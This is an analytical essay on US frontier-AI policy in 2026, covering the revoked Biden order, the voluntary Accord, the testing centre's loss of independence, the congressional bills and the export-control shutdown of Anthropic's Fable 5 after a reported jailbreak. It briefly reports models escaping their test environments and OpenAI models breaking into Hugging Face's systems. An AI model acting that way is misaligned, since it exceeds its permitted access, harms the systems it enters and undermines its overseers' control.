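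The controls and the request did not come from the template. Biden's order could not have delayed a release, and it required developers to report during training, when they still had time to change their plans. The 2026 measures mostly affect who can use a finished model. As Chatham House points out, restricting a model just before its release does not slow the development of stronger ones.

### The Accord and its deadlines

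Trump's next step, a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, relied on promises. He signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" was his new term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have:

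- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of them.

Companies should also make sure their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this clause to recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached beyond their test environments.

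Like the promises Biden obtained in July 2023, the Accord is voluntary and asks companies to look for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to bring in outsiders. But Biden's version also asked companies to publish reports on their models and work toward sharing information with governments. Under the Accord, the auditors report to the company's own board. The arrangement looks more like the way public companies supervise their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee, than like the AI safety template.

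Trump called the Accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and part of its job was to prevent "overregulation" (AFP, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

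The Accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. Each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and must set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is looser. Each company "will aim" to convene it by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

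As Stan notes, the companies did not agree on a deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its December promise by signing a contract, long before anyone examined a model.

Biden's order did not require independent audits, so it is hard to credit him for their inclusion in the Accord. Illinois had enacted its audit requirement in July, and members of Congress had proposed one the same month. Trump's officials may have borrowed the idea from either, or from corporate accounting.

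### The testing centre's second new name

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn, its second new name in about sixteen months. The change in its independence mattered more. In April, the month of the Mythos announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report from The Information that three senior CAISSI staff members would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

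On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), quotes critics who fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

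The centre needs both. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Commerce hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been running the centre. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The halt in publication weakens the case the Wilson Center made that month, which relied on the centre's published evaluations as evidence of a working testing programme.

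Government testing was the one part of the template that Trump's officials had clearly kept in 2025. A year later, they were giving the most sensitive part of that work to the NSA. Executive Order 14409 describes Commerce's role only as consultation through NIST, and BGR's comparison suggests that the May draft left the commerce secretary out of that process. If officials had returned to the subject because they wanted to restore AISI's former role, they would probably have given its successor more money, a permanent director and a leading part in the new benchmark.

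The move to the NSA has a practical justification for cyber tests. Testing a model's ability to attack computer systems requires secret knowledge of how real attackers work, and the NSA has much more of it than a small office in Commerce. But this reasoning would not apply to most of the other risks in Biden's order.

### What Congress took from the template

Members of Congress borrowed far more from the template than Trump did. On 4 June, two days after he signed his order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would require large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. California and New York use the same revenue figure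 and impose the same duty.

The draft also included a voluntary federal programme for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its three-year restriction on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, notes that the bill came only seven weeks after the discussion draft. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit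 Fathom, who supports the bill, said that rules written now would go out of date and that a competitive market of independent verifiers would work better.

Later proposals would give the government more power. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two stronger measures followed in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican.

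Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare these two with a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and the writers consider this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

| Proposal | Parts that resemble the template | Parts that go further |
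|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Revenue threshold, public safety frameworks, voluntary federal testing | A three-year limit on state laws about model development |
| FRONTIER Act, July, later revised | Transparency reports, federal evaluations | Independent audits and power to block models |
| MONITOR Act, December | Federal evaluations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Federal evaluations | Government evaluators inside companies and power to block models |

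Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. This supports Conner's view of current practice, even though they don't share his institution's politics. But a statute would create a known procedure, while the existing one depends on phone calls and an unpublished framework.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Anthropic was also circulating a rival draft. Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* and argued that it might make it even harder to legally stop a dangerous release.

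The Great American AI Act draft is good evidence of path dependence. Its sponsors could have started from Biden's order, Trump's order or nothing, but they chose a revenue threshold and published frameworks, both of which developers already knew from California. That choice saved the sponsors work and made the bill easier for companies to accept. The draft is poor evidence of lock-in, though, because the earlier form did little to stop legislators from proposing audits, embedded evaluators and licensing within six months.

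### A costly absence or a new alarm

The federal government may have returned to overseeing frontier AI because the disadvantages of staying out had grown, or because Mythos alarmed officials. The argument for the first explanation starts with the reporting duty that Trump cancelled. Under it, developers would have told officials about large training runs in advance and shared their test results, including results on finding and exploiting software flaws, the capability that made Mythos alarming.

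The events of 2026 also support Saif Khan's charge that officials were unprepared. They proposed a 90-day review and settled for 30 days, imposed export controls and lifted them in less than three weeks, and hired a director for the testing centre and fired him within days. A government with more experts and a working procedure might have managed better.

The US retreat left the country unprepared, but that does not by itself explain why officials returned. Mythos also alarmed officials in the European Union, which had kept its rules throughout.

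The federal government still had access to Anthropic's models after the revocation of Executive Order 14110, because its 2024 testing agreement with the company survived. The order's reporting requirement might not have covered Mythos anyway, since the model may have fallen below the compute threshold.

The tools officials chose are better evidence of their motives than the timing is. If they had mainly missed the information they gave up in 2025, the obvious step was to ask for it again. Commerce still had the legal power to do so, and had already drafted a rule that it expected to cost companies little. Trump's officials did not revive that rule. Instead, they built a cyber benchmark, a clearinghouse for software fixes and a way to get strong models to defenders first, all closely tailored to what Mythos could do.

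In later measures, politicians were again reacting to something a model had just done. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Accord's clause on unintended hacking came after several such incidents.

Lobbying is harder to fit into either account. Companies and investors helped cut the review from 90 days to 30, and some had wanted it even shorter. If developers had built their operations around government review and had trouble without it, they should have asked for a familiar procedure. OpenAI did ask for more money for the testing centre, which suggests that at least one developer valued a competent and predictable tester. That is a modest sign of dependence on an existing institution, but Trump's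 officials had not visibly acted on the request by November.

New dangers therefore explain the executive branch's return to AI oversight much better than problems caused by its earlier withdrawal. The unpublished framework could change that judgement. If officials use it to ask developers for their training plans and the results of their own tests, they will have quietly rebuilt part of the system that Trump revoked. Their reasons would be the most direct evidence yet of whether they had found it hard to do without that system.

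## What the departure cost, and who paid

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with almost no legal difficulty. He signed one order and had no final reporting rule to repeal. The government lost little money or administrative capacity, since the testing institute kept operating. The greater harm came nearly seventeen months later, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models offline, and it fell mainly on people who had taken no part in the decision to revoke the order. That harm is evidence of lock-in only if it came from giving up the template itself. If it came from having no settled federal procedure at all, a different procedure could have prevented it just as well.

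### What officials lacked in June 2026

The shutdown began with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, reportedly found one in Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive then raised it with the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks said that the jailbreak unlocked the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

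Officials had no agreed way to decide who was right. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that government and industry had never agreed how severe a jailbreak must be to cause alarm. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise criticizes the decision to pull the models because it rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the White House and Anthropic started work on a method for grading jailbreaks only after the models had gone offline.

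Two legal scholars, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), predicted this in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. On 26 May, after Trump cancelled the first signing of his cyber order, they warned that the country would have no orderly process when a dangerous model appeared, and that the White House would then improvise under political pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic seventeen days later.

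It is less clear whether officials also lacked information. LBC reported that Anthropic said it had worked with the US government on safety before launching Fable 5, while TechSpot reported that there was no advance briefing. Both could be true if the company dealt with government testers but not with the officials who later acted, though neither outlet reports this.

The staff shortage is easier to document. Axios put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million in July 2026, and the Associated Press later put it at $10 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's Action Plan. Kevin Frazier, who is also affiliated with the libertarian Cato Institute, told Axios that the government had failed from the outset to recruit and keep technical experts. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, has made a similar charge, and Frazier's agreement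 strengthens it because Frazier has less at stake.

The revocation did not necessarily cause the shortage, since the administration could have revoked the order and still hired more people. The $84 million is the cost of tasks Trump's advisers set in July 2025, and Biden's order had not secured the institute a budget from Congress either.

### Export law applied to a hosted service

Commerce had no procedure for this purpose, so it used export controls. The government did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical information as well as goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without asking for public comment.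 It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

Export controls fit poorly because Anthropic's customers never receive the model. The weights stay on the company's servers, and customers send requests and get answers back. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, not possession of a technology. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend them to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

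The choice of tool widened the damage. Commerce barred foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who Rozenshtein points out could include researchers needed to fix the problem. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts at the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions. An official told a journalist at The Economist that the agency's red teams, which look for weaknesses in classified networks, had lost it too.

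In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, blames these "ad hoc legal contortions" on the lack of a legislative framework. There was no such framework before the revocation either. Biden's order gave officials no power to stop a release, so even if the government had kept it, officials would still have had to persuade Anthropic or stretch some other law.

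### What the reporting rule would have changed

If Commerce had finalized its reporting rule in early 2025 and Trump had left it alone, BIS would have received quarterly notices of large training runs and, through follow-up questions, the companies' own tests of whether their models could find and exploit software flaws. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* counts this reporting among the tools Trump discarded that were meant to reveal the risks his officials later reacted to. According to Axios, companies would also have had to report whether testers could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards.

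The rule might not have covered Anthropic at all, since Epoch AI's estimates put all the company's models below the compute threshold in May 2026. The case for the rule depends on those estimates being wrong, which they may be.

Even if the rule had covered Fable 5, Anthropic could have reported only the weaknesses it knew about, and a tester at another company found this jailbreak. BIS would have learned about the model's general skill at hacking, which Anthropic had already announced in April. Reports from several developers would have been more useful, because officials could have used OpenAI's test results to begin checking Anthropic's main defence, that rival models could do the same things. But CAISI already had agreements to test both companies' models, so the government had another way to make the comparison.

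One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that export controls might have been avoidable if officials and companies had shared a framework for grading jailbreaks. That is a single anonymous opinion, and BIS's rule contained no such framework. But Biden had told NIST to write guidance on red-team testing and had tied later reports to it. Officials might have developed a common scale if they had spent seventeen more months working on that guidance and reading company reports. The most plausible loss from the revocation itself is that practice, more than any data.

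Better quarterly reports would have helped only insofar as the jailbreak, rather than hostility toward Anthropic, drove the government's decision. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a quarrel over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. The rule would probably not have stopped the June shutdown, though experienced staff with a common scale might have made it narrower or shorter.

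### Customers and allied governments

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. The company described it as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access to it until 1 July, although Anthropic's older models stayed available. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products also faced legal questions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company whose internal tools or automated agents passed requests to a controlled model might need to stop its foreign employees and contractors from using those tools or agents.

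Nobody has published a figure for what this cost. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on Anthropic's share prospectus, says the company listed the June restrictions as a business risk but gave no sum. Anthropic's warning of "material revenue losses" referred to the Pentagon dispute and to Trump's order that federal agencies stop using its models.

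The cost is not visible in the company's accounts either. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, and by about 47% in the third, to $17 billion. The whole 18-day ban fell in the second quarter, when growth was faster. Revenue averaged about $127 million a day in that quarter, so losing 1% of sales for 18 days would have cost Anthropic about $23 million, too little to notice in $11.6 billion. *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, from the investment newsletter Weiss Ratings, adds that three days is too short for customers to become dependent on a product.

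Investors had a longer-term worry. Fortune (2026) asked whether Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion accounted for a government willing to switch off the company's main product overnight. In June the forecasting firm FutureSearch lowered its probability that Anthropic would price its IPO by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so the feared delay did not happen.

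Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme, had grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries before the ban. TechSpot reports that the ban cut off Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand without warning, and that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence every government would need in a shared crisis. The European Union lost less, because its cybersecurity agency had been offered access but was not yet using the model.

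Politicians abroad concluded that their countries depended too heavily on American models. Prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the ban a wake-up call, according to Tom's Hardware, and the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country relying on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Froman expects some governments to choose home-grown or Chinese open models even though these are a step behind. That would work against the Action Plan's aim of spreading American AI, but so far the evidence is only statements. The European Commission and a group of British companies announced plans for their own AI tools at about the same time. RUSI says the ban fuelled this movement but does not say it started it.

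### What developers made of the new policy

The technology industry had donated heavily to Trump's campaign, hoping he would leave AI alone. By late June 2026, executives at frontier companies were telling Politico that his case-by-case decisions did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, The Next Web reports. One of them called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry yearned for a return to Biden-style regulation. Both articles retell the same Politico story, which relied partly on anonymous executives, so they show that some companies felt this way but not how many.

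The complaint was about unpredictability. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that companies had to navigate personalities and politics because they had few published standards to follow. An adviser to several large developers told Politico that the developers were "walking on eggshells" because any company that pressed for clearer rules might be hit with export controls next. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups wrote to Trump that keeping his review framework secret put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, because only the largest companies had seen it.

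Khan warned in June of "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" that would soon hurt profits. The restrictions did not last long enough to test his prediction. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners on 26 June and announced a wide release within two weeks. Sam Altman, who had called the restriction bad news, then told CNBC that the process had been very productive. He had reason to be polite to officials who might review his next model, but a two-week delay is also a small setback.

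Developers also complained about rules that differ from place to place. *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), an excerpt on Elizabeth Warren's Senate website, reports that barely a day after Trump signed his June order, the industry was lobbying Congress harder about the patchwork of state and local laws. A large developer must meet separate incident-reporting deadlines in California, New York and the EU, and no source estimates what this costs.

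Little of that burden comes from the revocation. The EU had already passed its law, California had its own reasons to act, and Biden's order did not override state laws. If the order had stayed in force, a company reporting to the federal government under it would still have had to report to California, New York and the EU.

### What the country gained

Supporters of the revocation expected faster releases. Biden's order could not delay a model, so cancelling it saved no time directly. The revocation may have encouraged investment by signalling that stricter rules were not coming. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) found founders and venture capitalists "ebullient" about the White House's hands-off approach that October, months after the export controls. But BIS had expected its reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies, so nearly all of these founders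 would have been exempt.

The stronger argument about speed concerns the 90-day review that Trump's staff drafted in May 2026. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accepted that participating companies would launch later than others. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months, possibly more than CAISI could handle. Cutting the review to 30 days saved participants up to 60 days per model, but only compared with Trump's own draft.

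Companies benefited only slightly from the lighter duties. BIS estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, so seventeen months without it saved the industry about 7,000 hours of paperwork. By comparison, Anthropic alone spent $10.6 billion on operations in the second quarter of 2026.

The most valuable gain from the revocation was the freedom to replace a threshold based on computing power with one based on what a model can do. The administration did not use that freedom until June 2026, nearly seventeen months later, when it ordered a benchmark for cyber capabilities. The commerce secretary could also have introduced a capability test without the revocation, because Biden had told the secretary to keep updating the technical conditions for reporting.

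By then the largest companies had lost most of their freedom. When Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the government early access to their models, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the industry's position as much like the one under Biden. If anything, more companies were now submitting models than under Biden, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements.

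### Leaving the template or leaving a gap

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the cost of switching systems and the cost of having none. Suppose Biden's reporting system is worth 100 to the country, a well-designed cyber test would be worth 130, having neither would be worth 40, and switching from the old system to the new test costs 5. A government that moves straight to the new test gains 25. One that cancels the old system and puts nothing in its place loses 60. That loss reflects the value of having some system, but an observer might mistake it for proof that the old system was hard to leave, when switching would have cost only 5.

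Whether each of the five losses is evidence of lock-in depends on whether the government would still have suffered it if a competent replacement with a different design had been ready in 2025.

| Cost | Who bore it | Size, where known | Would a ready replacement have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the order | The White House | One signature | No, but it was trivial |
| Too few experts | Federal government | CAISI's budget about $69 million a year below one estimate of its needs | Yes, if it came with money |
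| The June shutdown | Anthropic, its customers, allied governments, parts of the NSA | 18 days; no estimate in money | Probably, unless hostility to Anthropic was the real cause |
| Unpredictable decisions about releases | Developers | Up to two weeks for GPT-5.6 | Yes, if officials published the rules |
| Several sets of duties | Developers | No estimate | No, and a new federal design might have added another set |

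Only the last row offers much support for lock-in, and most of that burden would have existed anyway. A related burden may still grow. RUSI contrasts the EU's published legal basis for access to models with the classified American threshold, and allied testers cannot check their results against a standard they are not allowed to see. If this makes American evaluations less useful abroad, Washington will have lost something by abandoning a common form, though it could recover much of it by publishing the threshold.

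Officials also seem to have switched quickly once they decided to. They finished the new review framework about two months after Trump ordered it, and CAISI had renegotiated its old testing agreements. The framework's quality is impossible to judge because it is secret, but nothing in the public record suggests that Biden's arrangements hindered the switch.

The industry's requests also suggest that companies had not invested heavily in Biden's system, since companies that had would have wanted it back. Paul Lekas, who handles public policy for a trade group of software and AI companies, told Politico that there was "a real need for a formal process" and that companies were preparing a joint campaign for one. He wanted rules that companies could read in advance, but he did not insist on a particular design and was open to either an executive order or a law.
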